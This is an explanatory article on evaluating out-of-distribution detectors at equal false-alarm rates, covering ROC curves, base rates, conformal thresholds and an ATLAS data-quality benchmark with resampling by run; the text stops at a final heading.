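# Comparing out-of-distribution detectors at the same false-alarm rate

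## Detection rate, false-alarm rate and the threshold between them

A machine-learning model is most reliable on data similar to the data it was trained on. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution, or OOD. An OOD input might be a molecule unlike any in the training collection, or an insect from a species missing from the reference photographs. Models often fail on such inputs without any outward sign. In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) give the example of networks for reading handwritten digits, which often report 91% confidence when the input is random noise. An OOD detector checks each input and flags those that appear to be OOD, so that a person can examine them or the system can switch to a more cautious method.

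A detector that flags every input catches 100% of OOD inputs, but it is useless because it also flags every ordinary input. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a paper on software that searches computer logs for break-ins, Axelsson (1999) gives the example of a rule that identifies clowns by their large red noses. The rule finds every clown, but it also picks out Rudolph the reindeer.

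Describing a detector takes two numbers. The detection rate is the share of OOD inputs it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs it flags. A detector that flags everything scores 100% on both, and one that flags nothing scores 0% on both. A detector that ignores its input and flags 30% of cases at random has a detection rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. A detection rate is therefore evidence of a useful detector only to the extent that it exceeds the false-alarm rate.

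Researchers use different, sometimes conflicting names for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so they call the detection rate the "true positive rate" and the false-alarm rate the "false positive rate". Lee and colleagues treat in-distribution inputs as positive, so their "true negative rate" at a 95% true positive rate is the detection rate at 5% false alarms. In one of their main results, for a classifier of house-number photographs, this detection rate rose from 46.3% to 98.9%, with the detector still accepting 95% of in-distribution images. A reader using the first convention would mistake the 95% for the share of OOD inputs detected.

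### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most detectors do not output a decision. A score-based detector gives each input a number, higher meaning more unusual, and flags the input if the number exceeds a threshold. With an image classifier the score can be as simple as the classifier's lack of confidence in its best guess. Writing S for the score and τ for the threshold, Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, define the two rates as

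detection rate = Pr(S > τ | OOD)

false-alarm rate = Pr(S > τ | in-distribution)

Both lines use the same threshold τ. Lowering it puts more scores above the threshold in both groups, so the detection rate and the false-alarm rate rise together. Changing τ to improve one rate therefore risks worsening the other.

Each threshold gives one pair of rates, called the detector's operating point. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from very high to very low traces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Every curve runs from the corner where the detector flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Random flagging gives a straight diagonal between these corners, while a good detector's curve climbs steeply at the left edge, where false alarms are still few. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC, but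 comparing areas can hide the fact that two curves cross.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, points out that a detector in use operates at a single point on its curve. The rest of the curve still matters to whoever chooses that point. Wheat, Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, compared only detectors that output scores, because a factory can adjust the balance between missed defects and false alarms by moving a threshold on the scores, which it cannot do with labels alone. A yes/no monitor, which outputs only accept or reject, has one operating point as published and no curve.

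### Two detectors at different thresholds

Take two detectors, A and B. On in-distribution inputs, both detectors' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On OOD inputs, A's scores have mean 1.5 and B's have mean 2, again with standard deviation 1, so B separates the two groups better.

Suppose A's developers choose a threshold of 0.5 and B's developers choose 2.326. A's threshold is one standard deviation below the mean of its OOD scores, so A detects 84% of OOD inputs. B's threshold is about a third of a standard deviation above the mean of its OOD scores, so B detects 37%. A results table with only detection rates would show A far ahead.

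The false-alarm rates explain the gap. A threshold of 0.5 gives false alarms on 31% of in-distribution inputs, and a threshold of 2.326 gives them on 1%. With both detectors at 2.326, A detects 20% and B 37%. With both at 0.5, A detects 84% and B 93%. B detects more at both thresholds, so A's lead came entirely from its developers' choice of a threshold that raises thirty times as many false alarms. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026), a particle physics benchmark, does not rank detectors with different false-positive rates by their detection efficiencies, for the same reason.

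Comparing every detector at the same false-alarm rate on the same in-distribution data removes this distortion, but someone still has to choose the rate. In the example, B detects nearly twice as much as A at a 1% false-alarm rate and only about a tenth more at 31%. B stays ahead because the example's score distributions are so simple. With real distributions, which detector does better can depend on the rate chosen.

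### The base rate

Both rates are shares within a group, and neither depends on how large the groups are. The people who answer the alarms deal in counts. Suppose that 100,000 inputs arrive and 100 of them are OOD, a base rate of 0.1%. The two detectors then produce these alarms:

| Detector and threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
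|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.5 (original) | 31% | 84% | 84 | about 30,800 | 0.27% |
| B at 2.326 (original) | 1% | 37% | 37 | 999 | 3.6% |
| A at 2.326 | 1% | 20% | 20 | 999 | 2.0% |
| B at 0.5 | 31% | 93% | 93 | about 30,800 | 0.30% |

At the original thresholds, about one in 370 of A's alarms is an OOD input, compared with one in 28 of B's. But B misses 63 of the 100 OOD inputs, while A misses 16. Whether B's more reliable alarms justify the extra misses depends on how harmful a miss is.

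The last column follows from a formula that *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out for rare events in general. With base rate p, detection rate D and false-alarm rate F,

share of alarms that are real = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

When p is small and false alarms outnumber real ones, the fraction of alarms that are real is close to pD/F. A detector with a 50% detection rate can at most double D. F can fall by a much larger factor, from 31% to 1% in the example and far lower in some applications, so the false-alarm rate usually has the larger effect on this fraction.

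Axelsson considered a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so one record in 50,000 is part of an attack. Even a detector that catches every attack needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false-alarm rate, lowering detection to 70% reduces the share to 58%. With perfect detection but a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the share is about 2%, and Axelsson expected nobody to respond to the alarms. Axelsson acknowledges that the traffic figures are assumptions, but false alarms can outnumber real ones in the same way wherever OOD inputs are rare.

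*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) argues that the share of false alarms among all alarms is often the more relevant quantity for an operator, and the accompanying software includes procedures to control it. But this share depends on the base rate, so the same detector at the same threshold looks worse in a month with fewer real anomalies. Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate avoids this problem and preserves their ranking, because at the same base rate the detector with the higher detection rate also has the smaller share of false alarms.

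### Setting the threshold from a quantile

B's threshold of 2.326 came from a table of the normal distribution. Real scores don't follow a tabulated distribution, so developers usually use a quantile threshold instead. They set aside some in-distribution inputs as a calibration set, score them, and set the threshold so that the chosen share of the scores lies above it. For 1% false alarms and 10,000 calibration inputs, the threshold goes between the 100th and 101st highest scores. If new in-distribution inputs resemble the calibration set, about 1% of them will exceed the threshold. The error in that figure depends on the size of the calibration set.

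This procedure uses no OOD inputs. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) lists it among four ways to use a score. The others are to rank the inputs and look at the top few, to set the threshold at a value with a natural meaning under the model, and to tune the threshold on labelled OOD data. Only the last requires OOD data. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) states that in-distribution data are enough to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, while controlling the miss rate requires assumptions about what the OOD inputs will be like.

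Serrà and colleagues would take the quantile from the training set itself, which is risky because a fitted detector tends to score its training inputs as more ordinary than fresh inputs from the same source. For example, if a detector stores every training image and scores a new image by its distance to the nearest stored one, every training image scores zero. Any quantile of the training scores is then also zero, and the detector will flag practically every new input. Hennhöfer and colleagues make separate training and calibration data a condition of their statistical guarantee. If only the training data determine the scoring rule, it treats calibration inputs and new in-distribution inputs alike, so their scores are comparable.

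Setting the threshold on training scores does more harm in some cases than in others. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) set thresholds using a curve fitted to the upper tail of the training scores, then measured false alarms on held-out data. With a target of 1%, the false-alarm rate was between 0.96% and 1.14% on four lower-dimensional datasets. It was above the target on the two datasets with the most dimensions, which the paper attributes to a density model that gets worse in high dimensions.

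Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a larger error. Across 96 settings with image, text and document data, thresholds from training-side data gave a false-alarm rate of 19.4% against a target of 10%, while thresholds from held-out test data gave 10.0%. Balachandran attributes the excess to drift between the training and test data. If that is right, a held-out slice of the old training set might not have helped much, and a calibration set needs to be recent as well as unused in training.

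A correctly set threshold can later give a different false-alarm rate if the mix of classes changes. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) set a single threshold for 5% false alarms on an image classifier and simulated changes in how often each class appears. Some classes trigger far more false alarms than others, so the overall rate changed with the mix, and it varied more as the mix moved further from the original. They put a typical deviation at about one percentage point. For the 99,900 in-distribution inputs in the example, a rise of one point would mean 999 extra false alarms.

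### Why the false-alarm rate is the one to fix

The main reason to fix the false-alarm rate is that, before deployment, developers have the in-distribution data used to train the model but not the OOD inputs it will later face. Hendrycks and colleagues base their method on the premise that the distribution of outliers is unknown in advance, and Lee and colleagues add that the space of possible OOD inputs may be too large to cover with samples.

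A measured detection rate therefore depends on the OOD test set used to measure it. Suppose that detector B is deployed with its threshold of 2.326, and the OOD inputs are subtler than expected, with a mean score of 1 instead of the test set's 2. Its detection rate falls from 37% to 9%. Its false-alarm rate is still 1%, because the in-distribution inputs have not changed. The developer could have promised the false-alarm rate before deployment but had no basis for promising the detection rate.

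The false-alarm rate also largely determines how many alarms arrive each day, because the great majority of inputs are usually in-distribution. An organisation that knows how many alarms it can investigate can use that number to set the threshold.

### When a miss costs more than an alarm

Some applications have good reason to fix the detection rate instead. Wheat and colleagues contrast a food test for dangerous bacteria, where a miss can put a customer in hospital, with an inspection for paint bubbles, where a miss causes annoyance. Fixing the detection rate also makes sense for a detector placed earlier on the production line than a more accurate check that re-examines everything it flags. False alarms then add only some extra work, whereas a missed defect leaves the factory.

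It is also legitimate to compare detectors at the same detection rate. In the worked example, B matches A's detection rate of 84% when B's threshold is 1.0, and its false-alarm rate is then 16%, compared with 31% for A. Benchmarks routinely compare detectors this way. For example, *OOD-RL-Bench* reports false alarms at 95% detection. It sets the threshold from the scores of the anomalous inputs, which is possible because a benchmark includes labelled anomalies.

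*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) shows how to set a threshold for a target detection rate when OOD inputs are not labelled, as happens outside a benchmark. The motivating case is a survey of freshwater insects in which the system should flag 95% of specimens from unknown species and a scientist examines every alarm. The method needs a clean in-distribution sample, an unlabelled sample that contains some OOD inputs, and an upper bound, α, on the share of OOD inputs in the unlabelled sample. The score distribution of the unlabelled sample is a weighted average of the in-distribution score distribution and the unknown OOD score distribution. Subtracting the in-distribution part, with weight 1 − α, and dividing the remainder by α gives an estimate of the OOD score distribution. The method then sets the threshold so that 5% of this estimated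 distribution lies below it.

For a tolerance of five percentage points and 95% confidence, their theorem requires about 315,000 inputs in each sample when α is 10%, and about 35 million when α is 1%. The bound is loose, and on several benchmark datasets samples of roughly 1,500 to 14,000 inputs brought the detection rate very close to 95%. The corresponding false-alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% on six standard datasets and were higher on images. Overstating α by one percentage point or less raised the false-alarm rate by between 1 and 34 percentage points.

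In *Towards a Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Critical Applications*, Bougaham and Frénay (2025) trained on labelled anomalies and aimed to miss none, for use in industrial and medical inspection. Before testing, they chose the threshold that produced no misses. Averaged over the test data from six datasets, it detected 92.52% of anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 20.43%, so it still missed about one new anomaly in thirteen. They report 4.3% more detection and 12.2% more false alarms than competing methods. That may be a sensible trade for a hospital, but it doesn't show that their detector separates normal from anomalous cases better, because a competing method with a lower threshold would also have detected more anomalies and raised more false alarms.

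Liu and colleagues accept more false alarms when a single undetected case is a serious threat, and they see collecting more data as the only alternative. Their guarantee holds only if OOD inputs continue to come from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled sample, and an adversary has a strong incentive to use different ones.

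## Particle-physics data checks: a ranking that reverses at 1% false alarms

ATLAS is one of the large detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Parts of it sometimes fail, for example, when a high-voltage supply trips or a group of channels becomes noisy, so physicists check the data before using them in a measurement. *ATLAS data quality operations and performance for 2015–2018 data-taking* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2019) describes the procedure. Each run, or period of continuous recording, consists of luminosity blocks, usually 60 seconds long, within which the experiment treats the beam intensity and the state of the detector as constant. Automatic tests and human shifters compare histograms of the new data with those of an earlier, trouble-free run taken under similar conditions, and experts decide block by block what to keep. They certified 95.6% of the standard proton collision data from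 2015 to 2018.

Clean blocks are the in-distribution inputs, and blocks with a particle-detector defect are the OOD inputs. A false alarm discards a minute of good data, and a miss lets faulty data into a measurement.

Published detectors for checking particle-physics data use very different operating points. *MEDIC* (2025), which uses a simulated particle detector, reports false alarms on about 18% of time windows and proposes alerting the operators only after several anomalous windows in a row. *Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection System for Online Data Quality Monitoring* (2023), for the CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, sets its threshold to catch 99% of artificial faults and reports the share of alarms that are false. Neither figure shows how the detector would perform at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data*, by Renjie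 Wang, compares 13 detectors at that rate on the same data.

### Artificial defects in real collisions

The data come from a public release of 7 billion proton collisions recorded in 2015 and 2016 (CERN, *ATLAS releases 2015 and 2016 proton–proton datasets for public research use*). The release includes blocks that the experts rejected, but their reasons are not public. Many blocks may have been rejected for reasons, such as beam conditions, that don't show up in the histograms outsiders can build, so a detector that passes one of these blocks has not necessarily made a mistake.

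Wang therefore injected eight types of defect into the real events, each at three strengths. To imitate a dead patch of the calorimeter, the part of ATLAS that measures particle energies, the software deletes each particle in a small region with a probability of 30%, 60% or 95%. Other types imitate noisy cells, missing muon sectors and energy miscalibrations. Each defect lasts 2 to 12 consecutive blocks. The random noise, the differences between runs and the harmless oddities in the data are still real. But Wang chose the strengths of the defects, so the absolute detection rates partly reflect that choice. Comparisons between detectors on the same defective blocks depend on it less, although other defect models could change the order of detectors that perform similarly.

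A detector in operation can be trained only on past data. Wang reproduced this condition by sorting each year's runs by date into five groups and testing on each group after the first. For each test, Wang trained and calibrated the detectors only on earlier groups from the same year. The two years give eight tests, covering 172 runs with 23,328 clean and 7,293 defective blocks.

The main difficulty is that runs differ. A random split would have hidden this by putting neighbouring minutes of the same run into both the training and the test data. On a mismatch measure where counting noise alone gives about 1, a typical clean block scores 1.1 against its own run and 5.9 against other runs. Changes in the beams, the detector and the trigger (the system that selects which collisions to record) shift many histogram bins together, much as a defect does.

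### The reversal

Several of the detectors compare a block with earlier runs. The static reference measures the block's distance from the average of earlier clean blocks. The pile-up-binned reference uses five averages for different levels of pile-up, which is the number of proton collisions in a single beam crossing. The autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct clean histograms, and its score is the reconstruction error.

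The within-run scan compares a block with a reference fitted to the other blocks in its run. It searches the differences for patterns that failures typically produce, such as a deficit across adjacent bins. The learned detector is a decision-tree classifier trained on artificial defects. Its inputs are the same differences and a summary of the neighbouring blocks.

| Detector | False-alarm rate, threshold from earlier runs | Detection rate, same threshold | Detection rate at exactly 1% false alarms |
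|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-up-binned reference | 19.4% | 27.0% | 5.4% |
| Static reference | 9.1% | 19.2% | 6.9% |
| Autoencoder | 1.1% | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| Within-run scan | 1.0% | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| Learned detector | 1.0% | 43.3% | 43.3% |

With thresholds from earlier runs, the pile-up-binned reference detects 27.0% of defective blocks and the within-run scan detects 24.5%. The reference finds about 180 more defective blocks but raises about 4,500 false alarms, compared with about 230 for the scan. At one minute per block, false alarms lose roughly 75 hours of good data with the reference and 4 hours with the scan. When both detectors have a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, the scan detects 24.7% of defective blocks and the reference detects 5.4%.

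The scan also detects more at the reference's false-alarm rate. If an operator kept all of the scan's alarms and flagged 18.6% of the remaining blocks at random, the false-alarm rate would rise from 1.0% to 19.4% and the detection rate from 24.5% to about 39%, still well above the reference's 27.0%. Lowering the scan's threshold should do better than random flagging. The reference led only because its threshold produced many more alarms.

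The scan has an advantage because it uses information from the other blocks of the run, but it needs those blocks to work. They are available when physicists review a finished run but not while they are recording it. The scan also misses any fault that affects a whole run equally. The static reference is cruder than ATLAS's practice of choosing an earlier run with similar conditions, so its failure here is weak evidence against that practice.

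To show how much room for improvement remains, Wang measured the strength of each defect. With c the clean count in a histogram bin and j the count after injection, the strength in the most affected histogram is

Z = √( Σ (j − c)² / (c + 1) )

where the sum runs over the bins. If counting noise were the only disturbance, a test designed for that exact defect would detect it at 1% false alarms with probability Φ(Z − 2.33), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A defect with Z = 2.33 would then go unnoticed half the time even by a test built for it. Averaged over all the defects, such tests would detect 77%, and on the real data they detect 63%. The learned detector's 43% is about two thirds of that. Most of its lead over the scan comes from defects of middling strength: it detects 71% of those with Z between 5 and 10, compared with 12% for the scan. Above 10 both detectors find nearly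 everything, and below 3 almost nothing.

### A deployable threshold and a matched one

The table uses two ways of setting a threshold. The deployable threshold is the 99% quantile of the scores of earlier clean blocks, with a small correction for sample size. An operator could use it, but the false-alarm rate on later blocks can differ from 1%, and by a different amount for each detector.

The matched threshold for each detector is the 99% quantile of its scores on the clean test blocks. About 233 of the 23,328 clean blocks score above it for every detector, so the false-alarm rates are equal by construction. Nobody could use this threshold in operation, because setting it requires knowing the scores of all future blocks and which of them are clean.

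Operators can use the detection and false-alarm rates at the deployable threshold to see how a detector would have performed in use, while researchers can use detection rates at the matched threshold to compare how well scores separate clean from defective blocks at 1% false alarms. The matched results show that the static reference is weak, with 6.9% detection, but not that it rejects 9.1% of good data when set to reject 1%. With only the deployable results, a reader would have to weigh 27.0% detection at one false-alarm rate against 24.5% at another. Even a small difference in false-alarm rate matters. A version of the learned detector that ignores neighbouring blocks detects 35.8% at its deployable threshold, where its false-alarm rate is 0.8%, and 38.8% at exactly 1%.

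The two thresholds are not necessarily two points on the same ROC curve. The deployable threshold is set separately for each of the eight tests, while the matched threshold applies to scores that Wang rescaled within each test and then pooled. This is probably why the autoencoder detects slightly more at the matched threshold even though its false-alarm rate there is slightly lower.

Researchers in speaker verification have argued over the same distinction. Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021), in *Out of a hundred trials*, object to thresholds set for a fixed rate of false accepts because the rate is exact only on the data used to set it. On new data both error rates can change, so there is no single accuracy figure to report. They would derive the threshold from the base rate and the weight given to each type of error, using scores calibrated as likelihood ratios. This works well when examples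 of both classes are available, but it is harder to apply to defects nobody has seen. Wang's solution is to report both error rates at the deployable threshold and add the matched result for ranking.

Choosing a threshold using the test labels is a legitimate way to measure a detector's potential. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), software for evaluating speaker recognition, includes a measure for which the evaluator picks the best threshold using the true labels, and recommends it for the early stages of development. The matched threshold uses less information, because it depends only on the clean blocks and a rate fixed in advance. Such results are misleading when readers take them for performance in service. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, inspected the code of nine systems for detecting computer intrusions. For one of them, MAGIC, the paper specifies a threshold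 based on false alarms on harmless data, but the released code picks the threshold from the results on the labelled test set.

### Drift in the false-alarm rate

The learned detector's false-alarm rate of 1.0% is an average over eight tests. The rate was between 0.1% and 0.7% in six of them, and 2.3% and 3.1% in the other two.

Run 301918 accounts for most of the excess false alarms in the worst test. Wang trained three copies of the detector with different random seeds. In the copy examined in detail, 79 of that run's 140 clean blocks set off alarms, compared with 26 blocks in the test's other 29 runs combined. Without run 301918, this copy's false-alarm rate drops from 2.6% to 0.7%. All of the run's last 43 clean blocks set off alarms, so conditions probably changed partway through. A change in the trigger settings could explain this, but the public data cannot confirm it. The scan also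 flags 40 blocks of the run. All of these alarms count as false because experts certified the run, though the detectors may have responded to a real change.

Wang also trained and calibrated the detectors on 2015 data and tested them on data from 2016, when pile-up and trigger settings were different. The learned detector's false-alarm rate rose to 2.5%, above the intended 1% loss of good data. With both detectors set to a 1% false-alarm rate, it still detected 38% of defective blocks, while the scan detected 24%. A physicist would have chosen the same detector in either year, but would have needed clean data from 2016 to reset the threshold.

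Too little calibration data can also make a deployable threshold miss its intended false-alarm rate. Moon and colleagues studied a rule that sets the threshold at the highest score in a validation period. If validation and test scores come from the same distribution, a harmless new item exceeds the highest of N validation scores with probability 1/(N + 1), so the amount of validation data determines the false-alarm rate. When they used only a subsample of one detector's validation day, its median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464. A 99% quantile is more stable than the maximum because many scores lie above it.

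The ranking also depends on how many earlier runs the learned detector learns from. With two runs, it finds 13% of defective blocks at a matched 1% false-alarm rate, while the scan finds 22%. They are about equal with four runs, and with eight the learned detector leads by 31% to 22%. Wang suggests using the scan for the first few runs of a year.

### Resampling whole runs

The benchmark's 7,293 defective blocks are not independent evidence, because blocks in the same run share beam and particle-detector conditions. A defect that lasts seven blocks also gives an out-of-distribution detector seven similar chances to find it.

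Language-model tests have the same problem when several questions refer to one passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computed the standard error of a model's score on DROP, a reading-comprehension test. It was 0.44 points if the questions counted as independent and 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard formula for the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

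design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average group size and ICC is the correlation between members of the same group. The ATLAS test runs have about 136 clean blocks each. If the ICC were only 0.05, the design effect would be 7.7, and the 23,328 clean blocks would carry about as much information as 3,000 independent ones.

Wang allows for the correlation with a bootstrap over runs. It draws 172 runs at random, with replacement, from the 172 test runs and includes every block of each drawn run. Repeating this 1,000 times and recalculating the detection rate each time shows how much the rate would vary with a different set of runs. For the learned detector, the middle 68% of results lies between 39.8% and 45.6%. Treating the defective blocks as independent would give a range of about 0.6 percentage points on either side of 43.3%, roughly a fifth as wide.

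To compare two detectors, Wang calculates both detection rates on the same resampled runs and takes the difference. Miller gives the reason for pairing of this kind. For two results A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If the same runs are hard for both detectors, the covariance is positive and the difference varies less than it would on separate samples. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

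At a matched 1% false-alarm rate, the learned detector leads the scan by 18.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 12.5 to 21.5. The pile-up-binned reference trails the scan by 19.3 points, with an interval from 15.0 to 23.0, so the reversal is not due to which runs happened to be in the test. The order among the references to earlier runs is much less certain. The static reference detects 6.9% and the pile-up-binned one 5.4%, and even their 68% intervals overlap.

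### Defects missing from the training data

The learned detector's 43% applies to defect types that were in its training data, whereas the scan had no such examples. To test the detector on unfamiliar defects, Wang removed one type at a time from training and measured detection on that type. At a matched 1% false-alarm rate, detection fell to 18%, below the scan's 25%, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. At the highest strength, detection of dead calorimeter regions fell from 80% to 4%, and of missing muon sectors from 95% to zero. Some very large defects received low scores. According to Wang, this happened because the only deviations of that size left in the training data were harmless anomalies, and decision trees do not extrapolate beyond their training data.

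One fix is to combine the learned detector and the scan, so that a block is flagged if either one flags it as unusual. Their combined false-alarm rate must stay at 1%, so each needs a stricter threshold than it would alone. The combination detects 23% of unfamiliar defects, slightly less than the scan by itself, and the detection rate on familiar defects falls from 43% to 39%.

Changing the training data worked better. Wang replaced half of the synthetic training defects with generic failures, such as an excess in a random group of bins or particles missing from a random region. Detection of unfamiliar types rose to 34%, nine points above the scan, with a 95% interval from 5.8 to 12.7 points. Detection of familiar types fell from 43% to 40%. Wang recommends this version for operation, where no catalogue of defects is complete. However, the generic failures imitate the same broad mechanisms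 as the catalogue, namely local losses, regional losses and shifts in energy scale, so a failure with a different mechanism could still go undetected. Wang also chose the mix of generic failures using an early sample of 48 runs that overlaps with the test runs.

A detector trained on generic failures alone finds 36% of all defects, 11 points more than the scan, but the 95% interval for this lead runs from −1.8 to 14.6 points. The lower end is negative because of run 301918, which supplies 87 of the 234 clean blocks above this detector's matched threshold. In a resample that includes the run three times, it supplies 261 such blocks, more than the entire false-alarm allowance, so the threshold has to rise and the detection rate falls. A given run appears three or more times in about 8% of resamples, often enough to determine the lower end of a 95% interval. Without run 301918, the interval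 is 10.0 to 15.0 points. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to grouped data in economics, warns that resampling by group can be inaccurate when one or two groups are very different from the rest, and advises inspecting the distribution of the resampled results.

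## Setting the threshold from in-distribution data: the conformal correction of OOD benchmarks

Wang set the deployable thresholds for the ATLAS detectors at a quantile of earlier clean scores, with a small correction for sample size. Such corrections come from conformal prediction, a set of statistical methods that attach a known error rate to the scores of any model. The theory also shows how far the false-alarm rate can differ from its target when the calibration set is small. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) applied this theory to published benchmarks, which also measure false alarms on a limited number of in-distribution inputs.

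### The conformal rule

To aim for a false-alarm rate of α with n calibration scores:

1. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
2. Compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
3. Take the k-th smallest score as the threshold and flag every new input that scores above it.

With 1,000 scores and α = 1%, k is 991, so the threshold is the tenth highest score.

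The rule guarantees that a new in-distribution input sets off an alarm with probability at most α. The guarantee assumes that the new input and the calibration inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, and it exceeds the threshold only in the top n + 1 − k. In the example, 10 of the 1,001 ranks lead to an alarm, a probability of 0.999%. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the score distribution, so it also applies to poor detectors, though they catch fewer OOD inputs.

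Exchangeability holds for independent draws from a single source but fails when the data drift, as in the ATLAS runs. The guarantee also requires the scoring rule to stay fixed after training. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that some detectors in PyOD, a widely used software library, break this condition, so the guarantee does not cover them.

The "+ 1" in the formula matters most for small samples. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses the plain quantile of its calibration episodes and therefore describes its error level as approximate. With 100 episodes and a 5% target, the plain quantile is the 95th smallest score, which gives a false-alarm probability of 5.9%. The conformal rule uses the 96th, which gives 5.0%. With 10,000 episodes, the two probabilities differ by 0.01 percentage points.

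Many papers state the rule as a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

Flagging an input when p ≤ α gives the same decisions. (The formula printed in Novello and colleagues' paper has the inequality the wrong way round for scores where high means OOD.)

### The false-alarm rate of one calibration set

The guarantee is an average over calibration sets. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes a company that buys one expensive clean dataset and relies on it for all its future decisions. Among many such companies, some will by chance have a dataset that sets the threshold too low, even though the guarantee holds on average.

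For continuous scores, the spread has an exact formula. Let F be the cumulative distribution of in-distribution scores. Applying F to the n calibration scores gives n random numbers distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The false-alarm rate at the threshold is R = 1 − F(threshold), which is one minus the k-th smallest of these numbers.

Write ℓ = n + 1 − k, which equals (n + 1)α rounded down. For R to be close to some value r, one calibration score must lie at the threshold, ℓ − 1 above it and n − ℓ below it. Each score lies above with probability r and below with probability 1 − r, so

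density of R at r ∝ r^(ℓ−1) × (1 − r)^(n−ℓ)

This is the Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution. Its mean is m = ℓ/(n + 1) and its standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)/(n + 2)).

Novello and colleagues checked the formula on about 530,000 photographs of house numbers. They split the photographs into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, set a threshold for 10% false alarms from each set, and measured the false-alarm rate on the remaining photographs. A Beta distribution fitted to the 53 rates had parameters very close to the predicted ones.

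At lower targets the relative spread is much wider:

| Calibration inputs | Target rate | Threshold | Standard deviation of the rate | Chance that the rate exceeds 1.5 times the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | highest score | 0.99 points | 22% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10th highest | 0.31 points | 7% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100th highest | 0.10 points | under 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10th highest | 0.03 points | 7% |
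| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100th highest | 0.01 points | under 0.01% |

With 99 calibration inputs, the probability that the false-alarm rate exceeds r is (1 − r)^99, so it exceeds 2% about 13% of the time. With fewer than 99, k is larger than n, so no finite threshold gives the guarantee at 1%, and the only rule that satisfies it is to flag nothing. A guarantee at 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration inputs.

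### How large a calibration set a comparison needs

The minimum of 99 calibration inputs is far too few for comparing detectors. Detector B from the worked example, whose OOD scores average 2, detects 37% of OOD inputs at a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%. With 1,000 calibration inputs, its detection rate is 32% if the false-alarm rate is one standard deviation below the target, and 41% if it is one standard deviation above. Chance variation in the calibration set could therefore hide a difference of several percentage points between two detectors, or make equally good detectors appear to differ by that much. With 10,000 inputs, the range narrows to between 36% and 39%.

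The standard deviation of the false-alarm rate is roughly 1/√(nα) times the target. Keeping it to a tenth of the target takes about 10,000 in-distribution inputs at a 1% false-alarm rate and about 100,000 at 0.1%. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many inputs. These figures assume independent inputs. Grouped data, such as the blocks of an ATLAS run, require more inputs by a factor equal to the design effect. The same sample sizes apply to matched thresholds like Wang's, which make the false-alarm rates equal only on the test inputs.

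A developer who needs protection against an unlucky calibration set can use a stricter threshold. With 1,000 calibration inputs, setting the threshold at the 6th highest score instead of the 10th gives at least 90% confidence, by the Beta distribution, that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. The average false-alarm rate falls to 0.6%, and at that rate detector B catches 30% of OOD inputs instead of 37%. With 10,000 inputs, the 87th highest score is strict enough and the average rate is 0.87%, so a larger calibration set also reduces the detection lost to the stricter threshold. This confidence requires at least 230 calibration inputs, and with exactly 230 the threshold must be the highest score.

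The guarantee for the 6th highest score holds only if the threshold is chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues also construct margins that hold at every threshold simultaneously, so they remain valid for someone who looks at the whole ROC curve before choosing a point on it. One of their methods, based on the Simes inequality, moves the threshold in this example to the 4th highest score.

### Corrected benchmark figures

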